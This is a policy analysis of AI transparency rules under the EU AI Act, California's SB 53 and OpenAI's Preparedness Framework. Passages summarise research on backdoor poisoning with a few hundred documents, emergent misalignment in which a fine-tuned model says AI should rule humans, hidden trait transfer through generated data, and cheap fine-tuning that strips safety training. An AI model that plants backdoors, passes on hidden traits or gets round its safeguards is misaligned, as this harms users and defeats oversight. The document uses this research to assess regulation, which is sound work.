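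Overall grades hide large differences between sections. AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026) breaks down the scores for another OpenAI model with the same grades as Astra. The section on synthetic data scored 71% for usefulness, the one on scraped data 24% and the one on public datasets 8%. The lowest scores are in the two sections where the template has size cutoffs, although the evaluators blamed vague answers, not the cutoffs.

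### What the AI Office has done

The AI Office can order corrections and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission said in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) that the Office would assess whether summaries follow the template, and repeated that they should include the list of domains. The Office does not check whether a provider used a particular work.

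The Commission took its first formal step in late August 2026. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set of requests went to over 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office. That description better fits companies that ignored the duty than companies that published a vague summary, but the Commission can follow up on either.

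Requests of this kind come before any formal proceedings. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the AI Office has around 125 staff for all its work, and that both a lead negotiator of the AI Act and a member of the Trinity group consider this too few. If the Office insists on complete lists of domains, readers will learn a lot more about scraped data, but still not the names of small public datasets or most private ones, because the template does not require them.

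### A few hundred documents

Leaving a dataset unnamed is a problem in itself for copyright holders, but it matters for safety only if data below the reporting cutoff can change how a model behaves. In three lines of experiments from 2025, surprisingly small amounts of data did change a model's behavior, at least when someone had chosen the data for that purpose.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied poisoning, in which an attacker slips harmful documents into training data. They asked whether an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of documents. If the attacker needs a fixed share, larger models are harder to attack because they train on more text.

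They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model saw about 20 tokens per parameter, so the smallest trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into this text to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain phrase. Here, the hidden behaviour was producing gibberish.

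The backdoor did not work reliably with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size. The largest model was about as vulnerable as the smallest, although it had seen over 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents came to roughly 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The researchers saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

Producing gibberish is easy to measure and does little harm. It is unclear whether the same number of documents could make a model write unsafe code or ignore its safety training, which are more complicated behaviours. The largest model tested was also small by 2026 standards, and nobody has published a test of whether the number stays the same for a model like Astra. An attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters. Still, the experiment shows that a tiny share of the training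 data can change a model's behaviour measurably.

### Narrow fine-tuning

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the user had not asked for and was not told about. The examples did not mention politics, violence or AI. The fine-tuned model still gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, including that AI should rule over humans. It did so in about 20% of its answers to eight selected questions and about 6% of its answers to a broader set that the researchers had fixed in advance. The original model gave no such answers to the eight questions.

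In their comparison groups, fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, say for a class on computer security. Two datasets with identical code thus had different effects because of a few sentences around the code. A training summary could accurately describe either dataset as "source code", and a reader could not tell which one it was.

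The effect also varied a lot with the model and the amount of data. It was much weaker with 500 different examples than with 6,000, and a smaller version of GPT-4o hardly showed it. In a version of the study published in *Nature* in January 2026, the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers up to about half the time.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models on good and bad examples mixed in different proportions. Broad misalignment appeared only when the bad examples made up at least about a quarter of the data, with the exact threshold depending on the subject. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed it. So a handful of bad examples in a large, varied fine-tuning set would probably not have this effect. Emergent misalignment shows what small datasets can do when they make up much of one training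 stage, whereas poisoning worked with a minute fraction of all the training data.

That difference matters because the EU form has no separate cutoff for each training stage. A public fine-tuning dataset must exceed 3% of all public data in its medium, including the trillions of tokens from the original training, before it has to be named. Very few fine-tuning datasets are that large. Developers also write or commission many fine-tuning examples themselves, and they report this data only in a general description. In its summary for Astra, OpenAI wrote that it had worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real-world knowledge work, but it did not have to say how many.

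### Traits that pass through generated data

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues tested whether synthetic data can pass on traits of the model that generated it, even if those traits do not appear in the text. They instructed a model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any output that was not purely numbers and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning.

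They repeated this with a model that had become misaligned through fine-tuning on flawed code. They also filtered out numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The model that learned from the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open questions, while models trained on numbers from ordinary models almost never did. Other AI models inspected the data but could not reliably detect the trait.

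The effect generally appeared only when both models started from the same base model. The researchers also proved that, when two models share a starting point, a small enough training step on one model's output moves the other towards it, whatever the text is about. This suggests that the trait is in statistical patterns that only a closely related model picks up. Developers do use their own models to generate training data for the next ones, so this condition could plausibly be met in practice.

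In 2026, Draganov and colleagues reported in *Phantom Transfer* that they could also plant traits in more ordinary text, affecting several models, including GPT-4.1. The trait survived even when a different model paraphrased every example. This weakens the idea that developers could protect themselves just by cleaning their data, though here, too, the researchers planted the trait deliberately. Researchers still don't know how often harmful traits pass between models by accident.

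The EU form handles this risk better than the other two. It requires providers to name any general-purpose model on the market whose output they trained on, even if they used very little of it. So OpenAI named GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of data for Astra. If someone later found a hidden flaw in one of those models, people would know to look for it in Astra. But OpenAI did not name the "specialized internal and third-party models" it also used. For unreleased models, the form requires some general information but no safety test results, so a reader cannot check whether one of them had an unwanted trait.

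### Would a lower percentage help?

The EU's 3% cutoff is almost 19,000 times the poisoned share of 0.00016%, but the two percentages have different denominators. Souly and colleagues divided by all the training data, while the EU form uses only the public datasets in one medium. If all 260 billion tokens in their largest experiment had come from public text datasets, the EU cutoff would have been 7.8 billion tokens, compared with 420,000 tokens of poison. If only half had been public, the cutoff would have been 3.9 billion tokens, still more than 9,000 times the amount of poison.

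If the cutoff were lowered to 1%, the imaginary developer would have to name any public text dataset above 100 billion tokens, including its protocols. At most 99 datasets in one medium could exceed that cutoff, so the list would still be short enough to read.

The same change would do nothing about poisoning. For a model with 10 trillion tokens of public text, even a cutoff of 0.001% would be 100 million tokens, more than 200 times the size of the 250 documents. To get down to the documents' 420,000 tokens, the Commission would have to set the cutoff at about 0.000004%, and a provider might then have to name over 20 million datasets. If the number of harmful documents needed to poison a model stays constant, the percentage would have to fall further every time developers trained on more data.

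Naming datasets also does not reveal what is in them. Poisoned documents would most likely come from the open web and end up in a collection like Common Crawl, which OpenAI did name. A rule based on a dataset's contents rather than its size could cover a known collection of lab protocols, but a developer cannot report poisoned documents it has not found.

The protocols pose a different problem from poisoned data because they are genuine lab instructions and the developer knows exactly what they are. None of these experiments tested whether training on 200 billion tokens of such instructions would make a model better at dangerous biology. Seeing the dataset's name would give an outside expert a reason to ask, but only a test of the finished model could show whether it was.

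## Which later changes and added components need no new report?

Test results describe a finished model only as it was when it was tested. Developers keep training their models after release, other companies adapt them, and the software around a model can change from week to week. The imaginary developer later fine-tuned its model with 6×10^23 FLOP, 1% of the original compute. In the EU, the reporting duties for such a change depend first on who makes it.

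### Changes by another company

The AI Act recognises that fine-tuning can turn a general-purpose model into a new one, but does not specify when the company that fine-tuned it becomes the new model's provider. The European Commission decided that this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is again based on compute, and is met if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

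For the imaginary model, a third is 2×10^25 FLOP. If another company had done the fine-tuning, it would have used only 3% of that amount, so it would not have had to document the change, publish a training summary or notify the Commission. It might still have had separate duties for any AI system it built with the model.

For a given model, training compute rises in proportion to the number of tokens, so a third of the compute means roughly a third of the tokens. The original developer used 10 trillion tokens, so another company could add over 3 trillion without becoming a provider. Suppose the original developer had left out the 200 billion tokens of laboratory protocols, and a second company then trained the model on all of them. This would take 1.2×10^24 FLOP, or 2% of the original compute, and the second company would not need a training summary. If it had instead added 3.4 trillion tokens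 of public text, including the protocols, it would have become a provider and needed its own summary. The protocols would make up about 6% of that text, enough that the company would have to name them.

The Commission made the test relative because training on the same data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed threshold would require reports for small changes to large models but not for big changes to small ones. But a relative test allows larger models to change more without a report, and the largest models are often the most capable.

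Companies that modify a model may not know how much compute its developer used, since many developers keep the figure secret. If they cannot estimate it either, the Commission substitutes one of its own thresholds, so the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

| Original training compute | Limit if the company knows or can estimate it | Limit if it cannot |
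|---|---|---|
| 9×10^24 FLOP (no systemic risk) | 3×10^24 | 3.3×10^22 |
| 6×10^25 FLOP (imaginary model) | 2×10^25 | 3.3×10^24 |
| 3×10^26 FLOP | 10^26 | 3.3×10^24 |

The replacement limits are much lower in all three cases, so a developer that keeps its compute figure secret can leave its customers with more duties. For example, a company that added 5×10^24 FLOP to the imaginary model would count as a provider if it could not find out the original figure, but not if the developer had disclosed it.

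A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document only its changes and the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The company must then notify the Commission and assess and reduce those risks. The Commission's reason is that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks. This implies that the Commission expects the original developer to foresee the effects of smaller modifications.

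The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently use more than a third of the original model's compute, and calls the test "primarily forward-looking". It writes in its FAQ that companies become providers by modifying a model only "in exceptional circumstances". The guidelines have no rule for adding up successive changes by different companies, so three firms could each add 30% of the original compute in turn, almost doubling the total, without any of them passing the one-third threshold.

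Sometimes it is also unclear who made the change. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without giving them the weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The Commission decides such cases individually and may treat control over the weights as an important factor. If the original developer counts as having made the change, the one-third test does not apply.

### Changes by the original developer

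Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, points out that the final version explicitly limits the one-third test to other companies. If the original provider, or someone working on its behalf, trains a model further, it is still the same model. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, which builds its general abilities, and to include everything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, regardless of how much compute is used.

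The imaginary developer's fine-tuning therefore does not create a new model, and would not have done so at 50 times the size. The developer must still update the technical documentation that the AI Office can request and the information it gives to companies building on the model, and it must apply its copyright policy to the new data. Because the model has systemic risk, the developer must also assess and reduce the risks continuously, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions.

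Later training also counts towards the compute total. A provider whose model is below 10^25 FLOP must track its compute throughout the lifecycle and notify the Commission if the model will cross that threshold. The combined compute of small updates can therefore create new duties for the original provider.

Of these documents, developers have to publish only the training summary, and the Commission's template sets out when they must update it. A developer could train a released model to write much better code and revise its technical file correctly, while the public still had only the original safety report. Signatories of the Code of Practice must also check whether a change has undermined their earlier risk assessment, but they send the full result to the AI Office.

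### "Substantially modified" in California

AGORA's copy of SB 53 gives no percentage or test for deciding when a frontier model is "substantially modified" and needs a new transparency report. Each large developer has to define the term itself in its published safety framework.

Once a large developer publishes its definition, the definition has some legal force, because the developer must comply with its own framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. However, the developer can change the definition if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. Developers could set the threshold at a large increase in compute, a certain gain on tests or a new kind of output, so two companies that made the same change could have different duties. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified versions, but they do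 not need a framework, so they never have to explain how they interpret "substantially modified".

Later training also counts towards California's 10^26 threshold, so an update can turn a model that starts just below it into a frontier model. The act's definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". The most natural reading is that a company modifying somebody else's model must itself use more than 10^26 operations to qualify, but the act includes the original training run in a model's total and does not explain how to divide that total between two companies.

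### How much a little training can change

The Commission's one-third test is based on the assumption that a model changes significantly only after a lot of extra training. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives reasons to doubt this. It draws on a 2023 review by Davidson and colleagues of ways to improve a model after its original training, such as fine-tuning it, teaching it to use a search engine, or having it generate several solutions and pick the best.

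Davidson and colleagues expressed each improvement as a "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. Most methods they studied had a gain of more than 5 on the relevant test, and many had more than 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training. By comparison, a company that adds a third of the original compute raises the total by a factor of only 1.33.

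If a modification that takes little compute gave the imaginary model a gain of 5 on a test, the model would perform on that test as if it had been trained with 3×10^26 FLOP. That is three times the threshold for California's law, although the model's actual compute would hardly have changed. These gains apply to particular tests, so they shouldn't be multiplied together or assumed to extend to every skill. The evidence is also old. Developers now build many of these methods into their models before release, so other companies may have less room for low-compute improvements than they did in 2023.

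*DeepSeek-R1 Incentivizes Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 base model to reason through problems by rewarding correct answers. The model's first-attempt success rate on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This stage took about 101,000 chip-hours, less than 4% of the roughly 2.8 million used to train V3. Competition mathematics suits this kind of training unusually well because a program can check the answers. Still, another company could have made the same change using only about a ninth of the EU limit. Because DeepSeek made the change itself, the Commission's lifecycle rule would treat the result as a later stage of V3.

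Cheap training can also weaken safeguards. Williams and colleagues cite studies in which researchers undid the safety training of openly available models at relatively low cost, while largely preserving the models' abilities. In another study, researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's online service to follow harmful instructions. Further training on common, harmless datasets also made some models less safe unintentionally. Developers have worked on stronger safeguards since those studies came out in 2023 and 2024, but the 2025 experiments on emergent misalignment showed that training on 6,000 examples could still change a model's behaviour broadly.

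Compute is a poor guide to both kinds of change. It is a better measure of how much new material a company has added, which matters for copyright and for the training summary. The Commission gives this as one of its reasons for the one-third test, which makes more sense for those purposes than for systemic risk. The Commission's underlying criterion, a significant change in capabilities or risk, would cover many modifications that use little compute. But a company doing its own assessment has little reason to look beyond the one-third figure, especially as the FAQ presents it as the test.

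There is less evidence of actual harm from modifications than of what modifications can do. Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of harm by companies that modify models "surprisingly scarce". They suggest this may be because harms are hard to trace to a modification, and because the press tends to report how people misused a system, not whether someone had modified its model.

### Routers, fallback models and classifiers

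A developer can also change how a product behaves without training its main model. The AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems built around them, but *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that the Commission's guidelines never clearly define an AI model. It is therefore unclear where the model ends and the system begins in a product with several components, and whether some modified models escape regulation.

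OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones and a router that chooses between them. Once a user reached a usage limit, a smaller "mini" version of each model took over. The card focuses on the two main models, with evaluations of the others in an appendix. OpenAI also wrote that it continuously trained the router, using signals such as when users switched models and which answers they preferred.

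The system card thus covers the smaller models, though in less detail. But test results for individual models do not show how the product behaves, because that also depends on what share of requests the router sends to each one. Suppose the main model answers 2% of dangerous requests and a fallback model answers 6%. If the fallback handles a tenth of these requests, the product answers 2.4% of them. If a router update raises the fallback's share to half, the figure rises to 4%, although neither model has changed.

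Other components can have similar effects. A developer can adjust a classifier to block fewer requests. Memory, which carries information from earlier conversations into new ones, changes what the model reads before it answers. A tool can let a model run code that it could previously only write. None of these changes adds training compute to the main model, so they cannot bring a company closer to the one-third limit. California's test for a new report concerns modified models, and a developer could reasonably conclude that a new router or classifier is not a modified model.

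### One model, two scores

The harness can matter as much as these components. Davidson and colleagues included harnesses in their review of cheap improvements, although they leave the model's weights unchanged. The choice of harness could affect a model's result on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which the model has to work out how to succeed in unfamiliar interactive environments that humans can solve.

Suppose a model scores 60% with a standard harness used for every developer's models, and 90% with a harness its developer designed to manage the model's context better. The share of points the model misses falls from 40% to 10%, although the model has not changed.

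Readers who want to compare models need the score from the standard harness, while those who want to know what this model can do for a well-equipped user have more reason to look at the score from a stronger harness. A report that gave only one score without describing the harness would mislead one of these groups. The same applies to tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers used a weak harness.

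The gap would probably vary from test to test. In ARC-AGI-3, a model has to remember a lot over a long series of moves, so better context management could help more there than on short questions. But wherever the harness makes a large difference, a result from one harness is not a safe upper limit for results from another, even with the same model.

### Lists of components

Cybersecurity agencies have a different approach to documenting products with many parts, the software bill of materials. It lists everything in a program, and companies use it to check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum elements that such a list should have for an AI system.

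The list has seven groups of information: facts about the list itself, the system as a whole, its models, its datasets, its infrastructure, its security measures and its performance. The developer should list the models, databases and other software in the system, and describe how data moves between them and to outside services. Infrastructure includes tools the system uses, and security includes filters on its inputs and outputs. The working group does not mention routers or memory by name, but both would probably count as other software components. GPT-5's router and fallback models would therefore belong on the list even if they rarely handled a request.

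For each model, the list should identify the version and its lineage, such as the earlier model it was fine-tuned or distilled from. It should also include a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes whenever they do. If the developer hashes the weights, the code will change after any fine-tuning, however little compute it took, but it won't show whether the model's behaviour has changed.

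The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group also asks for each dataset's name, origin, content and sensitivity. Its guidance sets no size cutoff, so the imaginary developer would have to list its laboratory protocols to follow the guidance fully. The developer could mark a field as unknown in certain cases, for example if a component's maker gave no version number.

The general guidance on software lists, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, goes further on missing information. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partners from 13 other countries published it in July 2026. Whoever compiles a list should state whether a missing required detail is unknown or withheld. Recipients may treat a list as incomplete if essential details are withheld, and should have a way to ask about security-related redactions. The guidance also applies to AI software,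 although CISA notes that AI systems may need additional elements.

CISA also wants the list to cover every component, including the components of other components. If a flaw is found in software that is not on the list, the recipient should be able to conclude that the flaw does not affect them. Readers of an EU training summary cannot conclude that an unlisted dataset was not used, because the summary may leave out a dataset for being small.

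Both documents are voluntary, though the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of digital products to include a software list in their technical documentation. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, expects the G7 elements to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). The lists go mainly to organisations that buy or run the software, and a developer may restrict access, so the public might never see them.

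The content also has gaps. The performance measures cover security and matters like downtime, but not whether a model can help design a weapon. The working group considered adding a system's level of autonomy, which would help show how much damage a compromised system could do, but decided not to make it a separate element. It reasoned that countries may handle autonomy differently, including through safety rules.

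### A new report for every update

Developers and regulators have a strong objection to requiring a new report for every change, because there would be far too many reports. Williams and colleagues noted in March 2025 that Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, hosted over 900,000 models, many of which seemed to be modified versions of others. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for OpenAI models, which also allows modification, had grown from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. A full safety report can require specialist tests that a small company lacks the staff and access to run. The European Commission similarly defends its high limit as a way to let most developers build on existing models without an excessive burden.

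The objection is much weaker for original developers, because there are few of them and they know their models best. A large developer that adds 5% to a model's training compute to improve its reasoning could retest the relevant abilities and publish the results. The Commission's lifecycle rule does not require publication, even though the Commission's concern about burdening thousands of small companies does not apply to such a developer.

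The objection also depends on what counts as a report. CISA recommends a new component list for each version or update, including one that only replaces a component, and expects software to produce and read the lists. But it warns that cloud software changes so often that delivering a list each time may overwhelm the company that makes the software and the one that runs it. It suggests that the precise specifications cloud developers already write may help. Many AI products are cloud software, and a router that is always learning could need a new list almost continuously.

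Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for everyone, and rules that make original developers reduce the risks from later modifications, for example by limiting what customers can change. Governments would add duties for other companies only if those companies could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This would avoid thousands of reports, but it works poorly for models that anyone can download, because the original developer cannot control or even observe what people do with the weights. It also relies on original developers to anticipate changes by others, and Williams and colleagues themselves doubt that developers could predict them all.

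## Which capabilities do developers' safety reports leave out?

Developers that have to publish safety reports still have a lot of freedom to choose which abilities to cover. California requires no test results from some frontier developers, and under the EU Code of Practice developers send most results to the AI Office rather than publishing them. A developer's own safety policy therefore largely determines what outsiders learn about a model's dangerous abilities.

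### What California requires

*California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) requires seven items in its basic transparency report: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. None of these items is a test of what the model can do. A frontier developer below the revenue limit could complete the report in half a page without mentioning its model's ability to find security flaws, even if the model were the best in the world at it.

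Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which they involved outside evaluators, and the other steps they took to follow their own safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses its capability thresholds, but the act does not list capabilities that need a threshold or tests to measure them. The act encourages, but does not require, developers to match or exceed the industry's best practice.

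The act also forbids every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This gives readers some protection against false reassurance but much less against omissions, although leaving out a bad result could sometimes make the rest of a report misleading.

### Which harms count as catastrophic

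The summaries deal only with catastrophic risk, so the definition of that term limits what large developers have to report. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion are only part of it. The harm must come from a single incident, the model must materially contribute to it, and the model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
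- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Some invented cases show how much these conditions exclude.

| Foreseeable harm | Catastrophic risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert-level help with a nerve agent that kills 60 people | Yes | Chemical weapon |
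| A model gives the same help with a conventional bomb that kills 60 people | No | Conventional explosives are not on the list |
| A model carries out a cyberattack by itself and causes $2 billion in property damage | Yes | No human oversight |
| A hacker directs a model through every step of the same attack | Probably not | A human oversees the attack |
| A model helps with 1,000 unrelated attacks that kill one person each | No | No single incident is large enough |
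| A model misleads a million voters | No | No deaths, injuries or property damage |

The act then makes three exceptions. It excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model causes together with other software if the model did not materially contribute. It also excludes risks from information that is already public in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Developers have room to interpret this last exception. Every fact in a model's answer about a pathogen may be in some textbook, but a beginner could get much more from a model that collects the facts, puts them in order and explains what went wrong in an experiment. A developer would have to decide whether that help is "substantially similar" to the textbooks.

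### What the EU requires

The Code of Practice covers more kinds of harm. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, signatories have to assess four risks for every model in the higher class. Three resemble those on California's list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and loss of control over a model. The fourth is harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other risks, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights.

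Under the Code, the developer defines capability tiers for each of the four risks. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The developer also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. It therefore cannot report to the AI Office only that a model is "below the threshold".

In the Model Report, the developer must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make them unacceptable. The developer must also include a safety margin to allow for tests that underestimated the model and for improvements after testing. The report also compares the test scores with human scores where possible. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail.

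The public gets much less information than the AI Office, because when the Code calls for a published summary, it requires only "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards. The developer of the imaginary model would have to send the AI Office the model's biology scores and random samples of its answers, but the public summary might contain one sentence about biology.

Signatories can also leave out the public summary of a Model Report entirely if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. For each risk, the new model must meet three conditions:

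- the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen;
- the model scores no higher than the earlier model on simple benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk;
- there are no known differences that would foreseeably raise the risk materially.

The earlier model must have gone through a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. A model that qualifies is also exempt from independent outside evaluation and from six-monthly updates to its report. The developer must still send the AI Office a Model Report, including its reasons for using the exemption.

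The exemption saves work on models that add little risk, and a developer could not easily use it to hide a known problem. The imaginary developer would have to consider whether a difference of 200 billion tokens of laboratory protocols raises the biological risk. Small increases in capability are harder to control, because a model that qualifies and goes through the full assessment can apparently serve as the comparison for the next model. If each of ten successive models were 2% more capable than the last, the tenth would be about 22% more capable than the original. The Code calls for a wide safety margin, but not for a comparison with the first model in the series.

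### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, tracks three kinds of ability and sets two thresholds for each.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes all the work on a biological threat without human help |
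| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits useful security flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new attack strategies from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Does AI research better than any human, or speeds up progress fivefold for several months |

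OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before release if a model reaches the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity. It requires only stronger security if a model reaches High in self-improvement. A model that reaches the Critical threshold needs safeguards even during development.

OpenAI tracks an ability only if it meets five criteria. The ability must have a plausible way to cause harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An incident that killed 500 people would fall below that threshold, even though it would be ten times California's figure. OpenAI's other safety work covers many smaller harms, and SB 53 requires large developers to address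 California's lower figure in a published framework.

OpenAI places five further abilities in "research categories", which have no High or Critical threshold of their own. The five include a model's ability to act autonomously for long periods, to survive and copy itself without help, and to undermine safeguards. OpenAI intends to share summaries of its findings on these abilities "where feasible".

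An earlier version of the framework, which OpenAI called a beta, rated the current risk in each tracked category as low, medium, high or critical, before and after safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped distinguishing between low and medium. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk, but would now consider releasing high-risk models with suitable safeguards, and even a critical-risk model if a competitor had already released a similar one.

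OpenAI explained that each remaining level is tied to specific commitments. This is reasonable for an internal procedure, because a level that doesn't change how a company handles a model is of little use to the company. For outsiders, though, a move from low to medium was an early sign that an ability was growing. Models that would once have been rated low or medium are now all rated "below High". Readers can still look for changes in the test scores in OpenAI's system cards, but they have to interpret the scores themselves.

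*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent analysis, points out that the framework hardly describes the tests, so readers have to turn to the system cards. The analysis also expresses moderate concern about the thresholds, especially the one for cybersecurity. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objects that OpenAI downgraded or excluded key risks and that its own list of the changes was incomplete.

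OpenAI was still using these levels in September 2026, when it applied the framework's Critical cybersecurity threshold to Astra. They may not last much longer, because OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

### Persuasion

Persuasion used to be one of OpenAI's tracked categories. The company's recent models had already reached the medium risk level when it stopped testing specifically for persuasion in April 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI said it would address the risk through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations.

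These measures may well prevent harm, but they don't provide the same information as testing a model before release. An investigation can reveal a campaign that somebody has already started on OpenAI's own products, while a test could show, before anybody has misused a new model, that it is much better than its predecessor at changing people's minds.

OpenAI's criteria may partly explain the decision. A campaign that slowly shifts public opinion does not cause immediate harm, and it is hard to say when the damage becomes irreversible. It is also hard to connect a persuasion score to thousands of deaths. Persuasion therefore fits poorly into a framework built around sudden disasters, though it may still be harmful.

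The three sets of rules therefore treat manipulation very differently. The EU Code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation for every model in the higher class. California's definition covers manipulation only if it leads to one of the listed harms, such as theft by deception on a huge scale. OpenAI's framework does not track it. A developer that found its new model unusually persuasive would have to tell the AI Office, but might publish only a general statement. This is more likely now that OpenAI has removed the lower levels, because even an ability it still tracks no longer gets a medium rating.

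### What companies reported in 2025

Companies also differed in how much they reported about the abilities they did test. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared reports on leading models from seven companies and found that four had published something about dangerous abilities.

| Ability | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenAI, o3 | Meta, Llama 4 Maverick |
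|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Detailed results | Results | Results | Mentioned, no results |
| Cyberattacks | Detailed results, no formal threshold | Detailed results | Results | Mentioned, no results |
| AI research | Detailed results | Detailed results | Results | Nothing |
| Deception and misalignment | Detailed results | Results on abilities, not tendencies | Results from outside testers | Nothing |

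The Institute found no published tests of any of the four abilities for DeepSeek R1, xAI's Grok 3 or Zhipu AI's GLM-4. Their developers may have run tests without publishing them, or may not have run any.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI tracked similar dangers in different ways. Google DeepMind had separate levels for models that help people with cyberattacks and models that carry out attacks themselves. Anthropic tracked cyber abilities but had no formal threshold for them. It did classify Claude Opus 4 as needing stronger safeguards because the model might help with weapons of mass destruction, and it published a separate 25-page report on those safeguards.

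The reports also gave the most serious risks different amounts of space. Anthropic spent 36 pages on them, OpenAI 16, Google DeepMind eight and Meta one, though Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports each covered two models. Length is a crude measure, because a long report can still omit what a reader needs to interpret the results.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a standard they had helped write for reporting chemical and biological tests. The three reports were among the most detailed at the time. Under STREAM, a report should state, for example, how many questions a test has, which version of the model was tested, how well humans do and how certain the result is.

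At least one report partly met 16 of 23 criteria, but a typical test met far fewer. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for long questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores for a virology test, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores without confidence intervals.

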